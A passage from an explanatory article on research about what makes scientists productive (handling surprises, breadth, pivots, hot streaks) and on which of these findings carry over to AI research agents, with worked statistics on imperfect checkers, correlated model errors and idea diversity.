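| Contradictory results that the scientists followed up | 154 |
| Contradictory results that occurred again | 84 |
| Repeated results that the scientists explained with a theory | 51 |

More than half of all results were therefore unexpected. *DataVersify* mentions a preliminary survey in which biologists' own estimates were lower, with most saying that up to 40% of their results were unexpected.

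At first, the scientists blamed their methods for 196 of the 223 surprises, suspecting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. This was usually sensible. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not happen again, and they attributed another 33 to a fault in the method. Only a third led to a theoretical explanation, so a scientist who revised a theory after every surprise would usually have been wrong. Nobody knows whether the 69 surprises they did not follow up included a missed discovery.

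Dunbar found that early in a project, the scientists ignored surprising results that affected only a minor assumption, such as one they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention if the result challenged a central assumption of the field or came late in the project.

They also relied on each other. At four meetings, members of one laboratory had 176 exchanges about 18 unexpected findings and 23 about 22 expected ones. The researcher who later misremembered his discovery had expected cells that cause a heart disease to go to the heart and cells that cause a joint disease to go to the joints, but he found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the cells had in common. Everyone had assumed that a single mechanism let the cells into an organ and started the disease, but the discussion led the group to conclude that these were two separate mechanisms.

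There is less evidence on whether better laboratories handle surprises differently. *Kevin Dunbar*, a set of notes on a talk he gave in 2010, reports that laboratories that weren't making progress tended to explain surprises with close analogies, such as using one result in the bacterium *E. coli* to explain another. More distant analogies usually still came from within biology. In 16 meetings of the four leading laboratories, 57 of 99 analogies were to another organism and only two were to something outside biology.

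Experience may matter too. *How real science labs work* (2014), a blog post on Dunbar's research, quotes his finding that less experienced scientists were more willing to keep a hypothesis. This may be because experienced scientists have seen more of their ideas fail, but it may also be partly survivorship bias, since they are the ones who stayed in science.

In a controlled experiment, Dunbar gave students a simulated genetics laboratory whose results contradicted their first hypothesis. According to the website Global Cognition, students who tried to explain the contradiction tended to find the correct mechanism, while none of those who kept trying to support their original hypothesis did. But the students chose their own approach, so the more successful ones may simply have been better at the task.

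Dunbar thought the heads of the four laboratories stood out because they chose difficult, risky topics that often required them to invent new techniques. But he had no comparison group of ordinary laboratories, and because he selected the heads for their fame, he would have missed scientists who chose risky topics and failed.

### Can good choice be told from luck?

People usually judge how important a problem was after someone has solved it. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) discusses discoveries that could have been made earlier, including the discovery of sex in bacteria, for which Lederberg won a Nobel Prize, and contrasts them with premature discoveries, which other scientists overlooked at the time. In both cases, scientists failed to see the importance of something that later seemed obvious. Expert reviewers also saw the value of Capecchi's gene-altering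 project only once it worked.

A scientist with several successes may just have been lucky. Suppose 1,000 scientists each work on ten problems. For 950 of them, each problem has a 5% chance of turning out to be important. The other 50 have better judgement, and each of their problems has a 10% chance. On average, about 14 scientists will have three or more important problems, but only three or four of those will come from the group with better judgement. Someone who interviewed all 14 about their methods would mostly be talking to people who had been lucky.

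A longer record makes it easier to tell skill from luck, because luck averages out. The Q factor stays stable throughout a scientist's career, which suggests that something other than luck lasts, but this could be skill at solving problems or a good reputation rather than skill at choosing problems.

A better test would record scientists' judgements before anyone knows the results. Scientists would rank a set of proposed projects, other people would carry out all of them, and experts who didn't know the rankings would rate the results. Doing this with full research projects would take years, and it would be expensive because even the lowest-ranked proposals would need funding. The test is much easier to run with small computer experiments, which is why the most direct tests of this skill come from research on AI.

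## Does it pay to work broadly or to specialise?

Successful scientists disagree about whether to stay in one specialty, partly because people use "breadth" for four different things:

- knowing several fields
- combining distant sources in one paper
- changing topic between papers
- having interests outside science

Different kinds of breadth need separate evidence, because one can occur without another. A chemist who has studied one reaction for 30 years may also play the cello, and a paper can combine two fields even if none of its authors knows both.

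### Knowledge of several fields

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that broad knowledge has become harder to acquire because, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. People can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower area. Narrow specialists can do less alone, so they depend more on teams.

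For example, suppose a project requires expert knowledge of three subjects and people are willing to train for 12 years. If each subject takes four years to learn, one person can do the project. If each takes six years, nobody can master more than two, so the project needs a second person.

Jones tested the argument on patent records. Over time, inventors' age at first patent rose, and they became more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Inventors also specialised more and worked in teams more often in fields with more existing knowledge to learn. Age at first patent hardly differed between fields, which suggests that people in fields with more to learn narrowed their expertise instead of studying for longer.

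Nobel laureates and great inventors also now do their best work later in life than they did a century ago. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found that they had become much less productive when young and did not make up for it with higher output after middle age. The late start was closely related to the age at which people finished their doctorates.

These trends fit the argument, but they could have other causes. Competition for jobs can lengthen training, and expensive equipment can make teams larger. The comparison between fields is more persuasive than the trends over time, because changes that affected all of science equally can't explain differences between fields.

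Many of the most successful scientists nevertheless had a broad education. In an analysis for PBS, the physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein and the historian Michele Root-Bernstein reported that the vast majority of 773 Nobel laureates from 1901 to 2008 had formal education in more than one discipline. The laureates included winners in economics, literature and peace. But plenty of ordinary scientists also have a broad education, and many of these laureates trained when there was less to learn.

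### Unusual combinations of sources

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) studied how 17.9 million papers combined earlier work. For every pair of sources in a paper's reference list, it recorded which two journals they came from, then counted how often that pair of journals occurred in papers published the same year.

Big journals appear together often just because they are big, so the researchers needed to know how often each pair would occur by chance. They had a computer repeatedly swap citations between papers, while keeping the number of references in each paper, the number of citations it received and the spread of those citations over time. Each pair of journals then got a z-score:

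$$z = \frac{\text{actual count} - \text{average count after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation of the shuffled counts}}$$

Suppose two journals would appear together 100 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If they appear together 320 times, their z-score is 22 and the pair is conventional. If they appear together 40 times, their z-score is −6 and the pair is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

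Each pair of sources in a paper has its own z-score. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper highly conventional if its median z-score was in the top half of all papers. They said it had high novelty if its 10th-percentile z-score was below zero, meaning roughly a tenth or more of its pairs were unusual. The table gives the percentage of papers in each group that became hits, meaning the top 5% by citations after eight years.

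| Typical pairs in the paper | With unusual pairs | With few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than in most papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that were mostly conventional but contained some unusual pairs had the highest success rate. But they were only 6.7% of all papers, so they produced about one in eight hits.

Even most of the less conventional papers relied mainly on familiar pairs, since fewer than 4% of all papers had a median z-score below zero. Hits were most common among papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality. Papers with unusual pairs were more often hits at every level of conventionality.

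Familiar sources may help scientists find good ideas, or they may only help readers accept them, and we can't tell which from a paper's reference list. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton developed his laws of gravitation with his new calculus but presented them with accepted geometry.

The z-score also depends on how common the journals are. If chance counts vary by about their square root, a pair that occurs twice as often as expected gets a z-score of 2 when the expected count is 4, and 20 when it is 400. A paper may therefore score as highly conventional just because it cites big journals, and papers on popular subjects tend to get more citations. The pattern held within 243 separate fields, so differences between large and small fields can't explain all of it, but subjects within a field also differ in popularity.

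Teams found unusual combinations more often than individuals did. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of single-author papers, and the teams' papers were otherwise just as conventional. This fits Jones's argument that a group can have the breadth its members lack. Larger teams also had more hits with almost any mix of sources, so unusual combinations explain only part of their success.

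### The pivot penalty

Moving to a new topic requires more new knowledge than citing an unusual source. Ryan Hill and colleagues measured what happens to scientists who move in *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 study in Nature that covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with those that its author cited in the previous three years:

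$$\text{pivot} = 1 - \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_mb_m}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_m^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_m^2}}$$

Here each *a* is the number of times the earlier papers cite one journal, each *b* is the number of times the new paper cites it, and *m* is the number of journals. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. For example, suppose a scientist's earlier papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B 4 times and C 3 times. Her pivot is 1 − 160/250, or 0.36.

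The further scientists pivoted from their previous work, the less impact their papers had. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a summary of a Nature editorial on the study, reports that the penalty appeared in all fields and career stages and had grown over time.

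Pivoting may not have caused all of this drop. Scientists whose research is going badly have more reason to change topic, and their next papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed scientists out of their areas. When a journal retracted a paper, scientists who had built on it moved further from their earlier work than similar scientists who had not, and the impact of their papers fell. The COVID-19 pandemic also drew many scientists into unfamiliar research, and those who moved further did worse.

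The retractions are good evidence that pivoting itself reduces citations, because these scientists did not choose when to leave. But a retraction can damage the reputation of related research, which would reduce citations even for scientists who stayed. It also forces people to move before they have found something better. A scientist who leaves for a promising problem may therefore lose fewer citations.

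In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version also objected that rewards for a pivot might come later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the study had not examined the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer questioned measuring pivots by journals instead of fields. For instance, a biologist who changes topic but keeps citing the same general journals would seem not to have moved.

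The penalty is compatible with the success of unusual combinations. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots relied less on established combinations of sources. A newcomer can bring something unusual to a field but may lack the familiar knowledge that successful papers combine it with. Working in a team didn't remove the penalty, perhaps because a co-author's expertise only partly makes up for a researcher's own inexperience.

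The Nature editorial says that science should encourage and reward researchers who explore new fields. Rewards would help if newcomers do good work that others overlook, but if their work is weaker because they don't know the field, they need time to learn it more than rewards.

### Exploration followed by concentration

Pivots may also have benefits that appear only in later papers. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) looked at what 20,040 scientists worked on before and during their hot streaks, the periods when their papers had unusually high impact. They linked two papers by the same scientist if they shared at least one reference, then used an algorithm to group closely linked papers into topics.

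They then measured how widely each scientist's papers were spread across topics:

$$H = -\frac{p_1\log p_1 + p_2\log p_2 + \dots + p_m\log p_m}{\log n}$$

Here each *p* is the share of papers on one topic, *m* is the number of topics and *n* is the number of papers. If all the papers are on one topic, *H* is 0. If each is on a different topic, *H* is 1. (A related measure for AI research agents is ideation diversity, or how different an agent's ideas for one task are.) Six papers could give these values:

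| Papers on each topic | *H* |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 5, 1 | 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Before his hot streak, the chemist John Fenn worked on many subjects, including the behaviour of molecules on hot surfaces, and scored 0.55. During the streak he concentrated on his Nobel-winning method of turning large molecules into charged particles, and his score fell to 0.25.

Scientists in general followed the same pattern. Their topics were more varied than expected before a hot streak and less varied during it. When a period of exploration led straight into a period of concentration, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than at a random time. A streak was less likely than at a random time when exploration was not followed by concentration, or when concentration was not preceded by exploration. The same was true of artists and film directors.

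The 19.2% increase is relative, so if the usual chance of a streak starting were 10%, it would rise to about 12%. This leaves most of the uncertainty about when a streak will begin.

Concentration may also be a result of success. A scientist has good reason to keep trying topics until one yields a discovery, and then to stay with it. This behaviour would produce the pattern in the data, so the pattern doesn't show that a scientist who has found nothing would do better by concentrating on one topic. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and for each person's usual habits, but their data don't include what scientists knew about a topic's promise when they chose it.

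The topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, most cited or most popular one they had tried, which makes it less likely that they were only following early citations or fashion. They also tended to explore topics in small teams and concentrate on one in larger teams, which makes sense if an established idea creates more work to divide.

### Interests outside science

Scientists with major honours are more likely to have artistic hobbies on record. Priceonomics gives the results of a study from Michigan State University, where Robert Root-Bernstein works. Compared with the average scientist, the likelihood of having an artistic or craft hobby was:

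- 1.7 times as high for members of the US National Academy of Sciences
- 1.9 times as high for members of Britain's Royal Society
- 2.85 times as high for Nobel laureates

The Root-Bernsteins' PBS article gives a larger figure, reporting that laureates were about nine times as likely as typical scientists to have training in crafts or fine arts.

These comparisons have weak controls. The researchers found the honoured scientists' hobbies in biographies, memoirs, obituaries and similar sources, and counted artistic activity at any time after the person entered college. Their figures for average scientists came from a survey of members of Sigma Xi, a large scientific society. That survey was done in 1936, according to Inside Science's *To Win a Nobel Prize in Science … Make Art?* (2018).

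The difference in sources could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose 30% of all scientists take up an art as a hobby at some point, and each keeps it for a third of their adult life. A search of their whole lives would find the hobby in 30% of them, but a survey of current hobbies would find it in only 10%. Laureates would then seem three times as likely to have one even if they were no different from other scientists.

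Comparing laureates with members of the Royal Society is fairer, because the researchers used the same kinds of sources for both. Laureates were still 1.5 times as likely to have an artistic hobby. But biographers probably write more about laureates, and so record more of their hobbies. Root-Bernstein himself told Inside Science that people should be cautious about comparing such different data, and that someone with several jobs may have no time for hobbies.

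He also took over a study that followed 38 scientists from 1958 to 1988, four of whom won Nobel Prizes. The most successful used their hobbies as inspiration for their research, while the least successful tended to see them as an escape from work. Comparing scientists within one group avoids the problem of mismatched sources. But the sample is small (a third of it is about 13 people), and success may give scientists more freedom to pursue other interests and more confidence that those interests help.

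### When is breadth worth the cost?

Using a few unusual sources in a familiar field has the best evidence and probably takes the least effort, since a scientist can get them by reading or from a co-author. Moving to a new field takes more effort and is worthwhile only if it leads to something better. There is no good evidence that taking up an artistic hobby improves research.

By a rough calculation, a scientist who tries four distant topics and then settles on the best one needs a hit rate there about 18% higher than on her old topic to break even. Suppose that she will write 20 more papers and that pivoting itself causes the whole difference in hit rates in the pivot study. If she stays with her topic, each paper has a 7.4% chance of being a hit, so she can expect 1.48 hits. If she instead writes one paper on each of four distant topics, each has a 2.2% chance, so she can expect 0.09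 hits from those four. To reach 1.48 hits in total, each of the other 16 papers, all on the best new topic, needs an 8.7% chance of being a hit.

If she has only ten papers left to write, the new topic must be 47% better. Exploring is therefore more worthwhile early in a career, when she has more time to use what she finds. She also loses less by exploring if she can judge a topic from reading or a short trial before committing to a full paper. But knowing too little of any field makes it hard to recognise a promising topic, so even a scientist who plans to explore needs to learn at least one field well.

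## When would a finding about scientists apply to an AI system?

A trait can predict a scientist's output for three reasons. It may cause good work, as having many students does by adding labour. It may only accompany another advantage, the way long hours may accompany seniority. Or institutions may reward it, as when an early grant brought Dutch scientists more funding later. Copying a trait in an AI research agent helps only if the trait causes good work. A trait that accompanies an advantage can still help an employer choose people, but giving an agent the trait wouldn't give the agent the advantage.

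Even if something does make scientists more productive, it may work through a mechanism that agents lack. The Howard Hughes programme may help biologists partly by easing their fear of losing funding after an early failure, and an agent has no career to protect. So builders need to ask whether the mechanism has a counterpart in an agent, and what they could measure to find out. The table applies this test to the main findings about scientists, though several of the mechanisms are uncertain.

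| Trait | Likely mechanism | Counterpart in an agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | Mostly causes good work | The model's general capability | Results of different models with the same scaffold and computing budget |
| Long hours | Unclear; may come with seniority | Computing time | How results improve as the budget grows |
| Applying again after a rejection | Gives another chance of a grant | None | Nothing |
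| Staying with a failing project | Helps only if the project is feasible | How long the agent pursues one idea | Results with different limits on time per idea |
| Early success | Brings money and recognition | Only if the scaffold gives early leaders more computing time | Results with equal and unequal shares |
| A large group | Adds labour | Copies of the agent | Results per unit of computing time as copies are added |
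| A few unusual sources | May improve ideas or mark a popular subject | The papers the agent reads | Results when builders vary the papers at random |
| Exploring, then concentrating | May cause success or follow from it | The order of the search | Results with different splits of one budget |
| Following up surprises | Separates faulty methods from discoveries | Repeating odd results | Errors caught and discoveries missed |
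| An artistic hobby | Probably reflects uneven records | None | Nothing |

### What is scarce for an agent

Scientists have limited energy and limited years in which to learn, whereas agents don't tire and a builder can run a thousand copies at once. Models are also trained on text from many fields. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) suggests that this breadth could be an essential advantage, because it may free AI from the burden of knowledge that makes people specialise.

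Agents need computing time, and someone or something has to check their results. These constraints can change which habits are best. In the model of failing projects described earlier, the best time limit was five months when a new project took two months to set up. If set-up took three days, the best limit would be one month. An agent that can start a new experiment quickly therefore has less reason to persist with one idea than a biologist who has to re-equip a laboratory.

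### Many attempts and an imperfect checker

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$$

This is the same calculation as for a scientist's hits under the equal-odds rule. But an agent that makes 100 attempts still needs to find the successful ones. Suppose a checking program accepts 80% of successes and 5% of failures.

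| | Average number in 100 attempts | Number the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 1.6 |
| Failures | 98 | 4.9 |
| Total | 100 | 6.5 |

Only 1.6 of the 6.5 accepted results are real, or about one in four. With 10,000 attempts the checker would accept 160 successes and 490 failures, which is the same proportion. Other changes would help:

- If the checker accepted every success, 29% of accepted results would be real.
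- If the agent succeeded in 4% of attempts, 40% would be real.
- If the checker accepted only 1% of failures, 62% would be real.

Better rejection of failures helps most because failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1.

Even the original checker saves people a lot of work. Someone who read every attempt would read 50 for each success, but only about four if they read just the ones the checker accepted. But if nobody reads the accepted results before using them, the checker can do more harm than good. When one accepted result in four is real, this happens if a false result does more than about a third as much harm as a real one does good.

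In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models write code until it passed a standard set of tests, then ran more thorough tests that the models had not seen. Among code that passed the standard tests, code from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers applied a penalty for wrong code that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Models solve the easy problems early, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where code that passes is more likely to be wrong.

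The same arithmetic appeared in practice in December 2025, when Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open. Aletheia has a built-in checker that reads proofs in ordinary language, and it returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, mathematicians could grade 200 of these. They found that 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem, and 13 answered the intended question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that eight of the 13 were already in the literature. It also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

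A proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every logical step, removes most of this difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

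Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. That mismatch was the problem with 50 of Aletheia's answers. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that abundant proof checking therefore doesn't remove the need for human judgement. Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so builders can't assume habits that work in mathematics will work elsewhere.

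### When attempts are alike

The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and an agent's attempts often aren't, partly because it repeats ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an experiment by Si and colleagues in which a language model produced 4,000 research ideas on a topic, of which only about 200 were unique. If 100 attempts contained only five different ideas, and repeating an idea never changed the result, the chance of at least one success would be 10% instead of 87%. Repetition probably matters less in a batch of 100 than in one of 4,000, because duplicates become more common as a model runs out of new ideas.

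Attempts can also be alike because the agent cannot solve some problems at all. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 4% of the problems and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but even after 100 attempts at each problem, the agent will solve only 4% of them.

An AI model's repeated attempts at the same task can be far from independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 58% of single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, the model would almost never pass a task all 20 times, but it did so on 47% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, passed only 18% of tasks every time but 94% at least once, so extra attempts can still be very useful for a model whose results vary.

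Using several different models helps less than it might seem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared the ideas in published papers with ideas that models produced from the same earlier work. The ideas from every model family covered a much narrower range. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

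Shared mistakes weaken checking too. In the worked example, adding a second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of real results from 25% to 84% if its errors were independent of the first checker's. A second checker that made exactly the same errors would add nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

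A builder who has an AI agent make more attempts, as productive scientists do, should count only the attempts that differ from one another and expect the benefit to depend on the checker that evaluates them.

### Multiplying abilities and bottlenecks

Shockley's model, in which output is the product of eight abilities, suggests that improving any one of them pays off in full. Jones's 2025 model gives a different answer for machines. It treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and its main equation is

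$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0$$

*Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival after a heart attack, and *Ż* is its rate of progress. *r*(*j*) is the output at task *j*, and the integral adds up all the tasks. *ζ* is a constant, and *φ* sets whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises. *θ*, the most important term, sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. When *θ* is −1, the bracket is the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that low values dominate.

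The two models can be compared by assuming eight equal steps and keeping the effort on each step the same.

| Change | Output in Shockley's model | Output in Jones's model (*θ* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight steps improve by 50% | 26 times | 1.5 times |
| One step becomes 100 times better | 100 times | 1.14 times |
| Seven steps become 100 times better | 100 trillion times | 7.5 times |
| One step fails completely | 0 | 0 |

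Shockley's model was meant to explain differences between people, and nobody is 100 times better than a colleague at every step. The model gives absurd results for machines, which can be that much better at some steps. Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) makes the same point about computers in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive.

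Benjamin Jones also allows research budgets to shift towards the slow tasks. Suppose that machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and *θ* is −1. If those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast, or 1.44 times as fast if AI could do only half of the machines' tasks. Automating people's tasks has a much larger effect. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of people's current tasks would make progress up to four times as fast, and automating 90% would make it up to 225 times as fast.

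These figures depend heavily on *θ*. Jones takes the value of −1 from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams with different members and estimated *θ* for the median of hundreds of fields. Machines may combine with people differently from how people combine with each other. Jones expects much larger gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, than in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development.

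If an agent's slowest step largely limits its output, the best trait to copy from scientists is one that improves that step. Scientists gain from writing quickly because writing takes much of their time. An agent already writes quickly, so it would gain more from choosing experiments that need less computing time or producing results that people can check easily.

### Personality tests for language models

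Feist's finding that creative scientists are more open than their colleagues came from questionnaires, which language models can also answer. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defines, for AI models, three properties that determine whether those answers mean anything. A test is *reliable* if it gives similar results when repeated or reworded. It is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. It has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in different groups or settings. For example, a question about doing chores promptly may measure conscientiousness in people but not in language models, which have no chores to do.

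Some results are encouraging. In *MindShift* (2025), prompts meant to shift a model's personality moved large models' scores on a clinical questionnaire in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) could identify a model from its answer pattern across repeated runs, though the pattern differed between English and Chinese.

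Other studies found that psychometric tests work less well on language models. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues in which models' scores changed with the wording and order of the questions and with the earlier conversation. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews studies in which models' answers did not group into the traits that the same questions reveal in people.

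A builder most needs to know whether a model's answers to a personality questionnaire predict what it does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this in 11 models with four tasks, which measured risk-taking, giving in to others' opinions, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Scores on the five broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, since only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant and two of those were in the direction opposite to the one expected. Broad traits also predict specific behaviour weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

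Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better when the model answered them in the same conversation as the task. The average correlation was then 0.40, similar to that for people, excluding implicit bias, where the models did the opposite of what they said they intended. But the earlier answers may have influenced the behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions to a separate conversation, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to others, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models still showed a clear link between their answers and their behaviour overall.

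Giving the models characters to play made their descriptions of themselves more consistent, but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. None of the tasks involved research, but the result suggests that telling an agent it is a conscientious scientist may not make it careful. It would be better to count how often the agent repeats an experiment that gave a surprising result or finds a fault in its own code.

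### Why comparing 20 models can mislead

A behaviour measured in AI models may correlate with better research without causing it. Suppose a researcher tests 20 models and finds that those with more varied ideas do better research. Newer models may have more varied ideas and also write better code, and the better code might explain the whole difference.

Release date alone can produce a convincing result. If variety and research scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with release date, and no other connection, they will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. With 20 models, anything above about 0.44 counts as statistically significant. The researcher can remove the influence of date with a partial correlation:

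$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is variety, *y* is the research score and *z* is release date. In this example the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero.

A correlation of 0.7 with release date is realistic. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings) on 12 tests and found that a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. A single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

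Zhu recommends comparing models released at around the same time. Such models can still differ in capability, and because they differ less from one another, the comparison can also cause range restriction. *Safetywashing* (2024) checks the influence of capability directly by combining many capability tests into one score and measuring how closely another test correlates with it. However, adjusting for capability can remove a real effect. If varied ideas help make a model capable, the adjustment will hide some of their benefit.

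Twenty models are also too few to support many firm conclusions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that an apparent trade-off between two safety tests in a small set of models disappeared in a set of 18. If the 20 models come from five developers, they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones, because models from the same developer tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

An experiment on a single model avoids most of these problems. The builder changes one habit, assigns runs to the old or new version at random, and gives both the same computing budget. Capability and release date are then the same in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, the builder needs about 390 independent runs of each version. These should be spread over many tasks, because repeated attempts at one task often give similar results. The result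 applies only to that model and scaffold. A stronger model may already have the habit, so builders need to repeat the experiment when they change models.

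## Which habits go with success in AI research agents?

Researchers can record everything an AI research agent does, including the ideas it abandons, which scientists' publication records leave out.

### Variety of ideas

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied breadth in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The runs used six language models and more than one scaffold. An agent wins a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

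Each run begins with up to five draft ideas, which the agent then debugs and improves. The researchers measured ideation diversity by the kinds of model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or neural networks for images. They used an entropy formula like the one Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues applied to scientists' topics around a hot streak, but with base-2 logarithms and no division by log *n*. With five plans, the score ranges from 0 if all are for the same kind of model to 2.32 if each is for a different kind.

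Agents with more varied plans won more medals. Agents using the three stronger language models tried an average of 3.5 kinds of model in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for agents using the three weaker ones. But the stronger language models may have been better at everything, so this comparison can't show that variety helped.

The variety of first drafts also depended on the scaffold. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, 70% of one scaffold's first drafts used just two kinds of model, while 68% of another's were spread over four. Builders can therefore change how varied an agent's drafts are without changing the language model.

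To test whether variety causes success, the researchers ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with a single language model, DeepSeek R1, and two scaffolds. The ordinary agents had three features that encourage variety:

- They saw descriptions of their earlier drafts.
- Their instructions asked for a simple idea first, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones.
- Their instructions asked for a different approach each time.

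To create the low-variety agents, the researchers removed the instructions about complexity and different approaches. They kept the descriptions of earlier drafts but told the agents to come up with similar ideas. The share of competitions in which agents tried no more than two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one scaffold and 8.4 with the other. With ten runs per competition, that is about 15 and 18 fewer medals in 220 runs with each scaffold.

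This is much better evidence than the correlation, because both versions used the same language model. But the new instructions may have changed more than variety. An agent that isn't asked for a simple first idea may start with something too hard and have nothing to fall back on. An agent told to stay close to its earlier drafts may also stick with a failing approach for longer. A cleaner test would keep the instructions about complexity in both versions and change only the request for variety.

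The failures fit these explanations. The share of runs with at least one valid entry fell from 98% to 92% with one scaffold and 90% with the other, mainly because of two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to use. Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that these two competitions account for about half of the lost medals, which would mean the medal rate fell by only about four or five points in the other 20.

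A toy example shows how variety protects an agent when it can't get some kinds of model to work. Suppose an agent can get any given kind to work in 90% of competitions, and trying again with the same kind never helps. If all its drafts use one kind, it will have no valid entry in 10% of competitions. With two kinds, that falls to 1%, provided success with one is unrelated to success with the other. This benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding. The researchers expect variety to remain useful for exploring solutions, but they could not measure that benefit separately.

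Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, had no effect on the medal rate. A higher temperature may only vary the wording of a plan without changing the kind of model the plan proposes, or it may make the agent's code worse.

The closest human parallel is scientists exploring several topics before concentrating on one, since these agents also draft several ideas and then improve the best. But exploring helps scientists learn which topic is promising, whereas much of the agents' benefit from variety came from having a backup when their code failed. The experiment only reduced variety below its usual level, so it doesn't show that agents would benefit from more variety than usual.

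### When breadth pays

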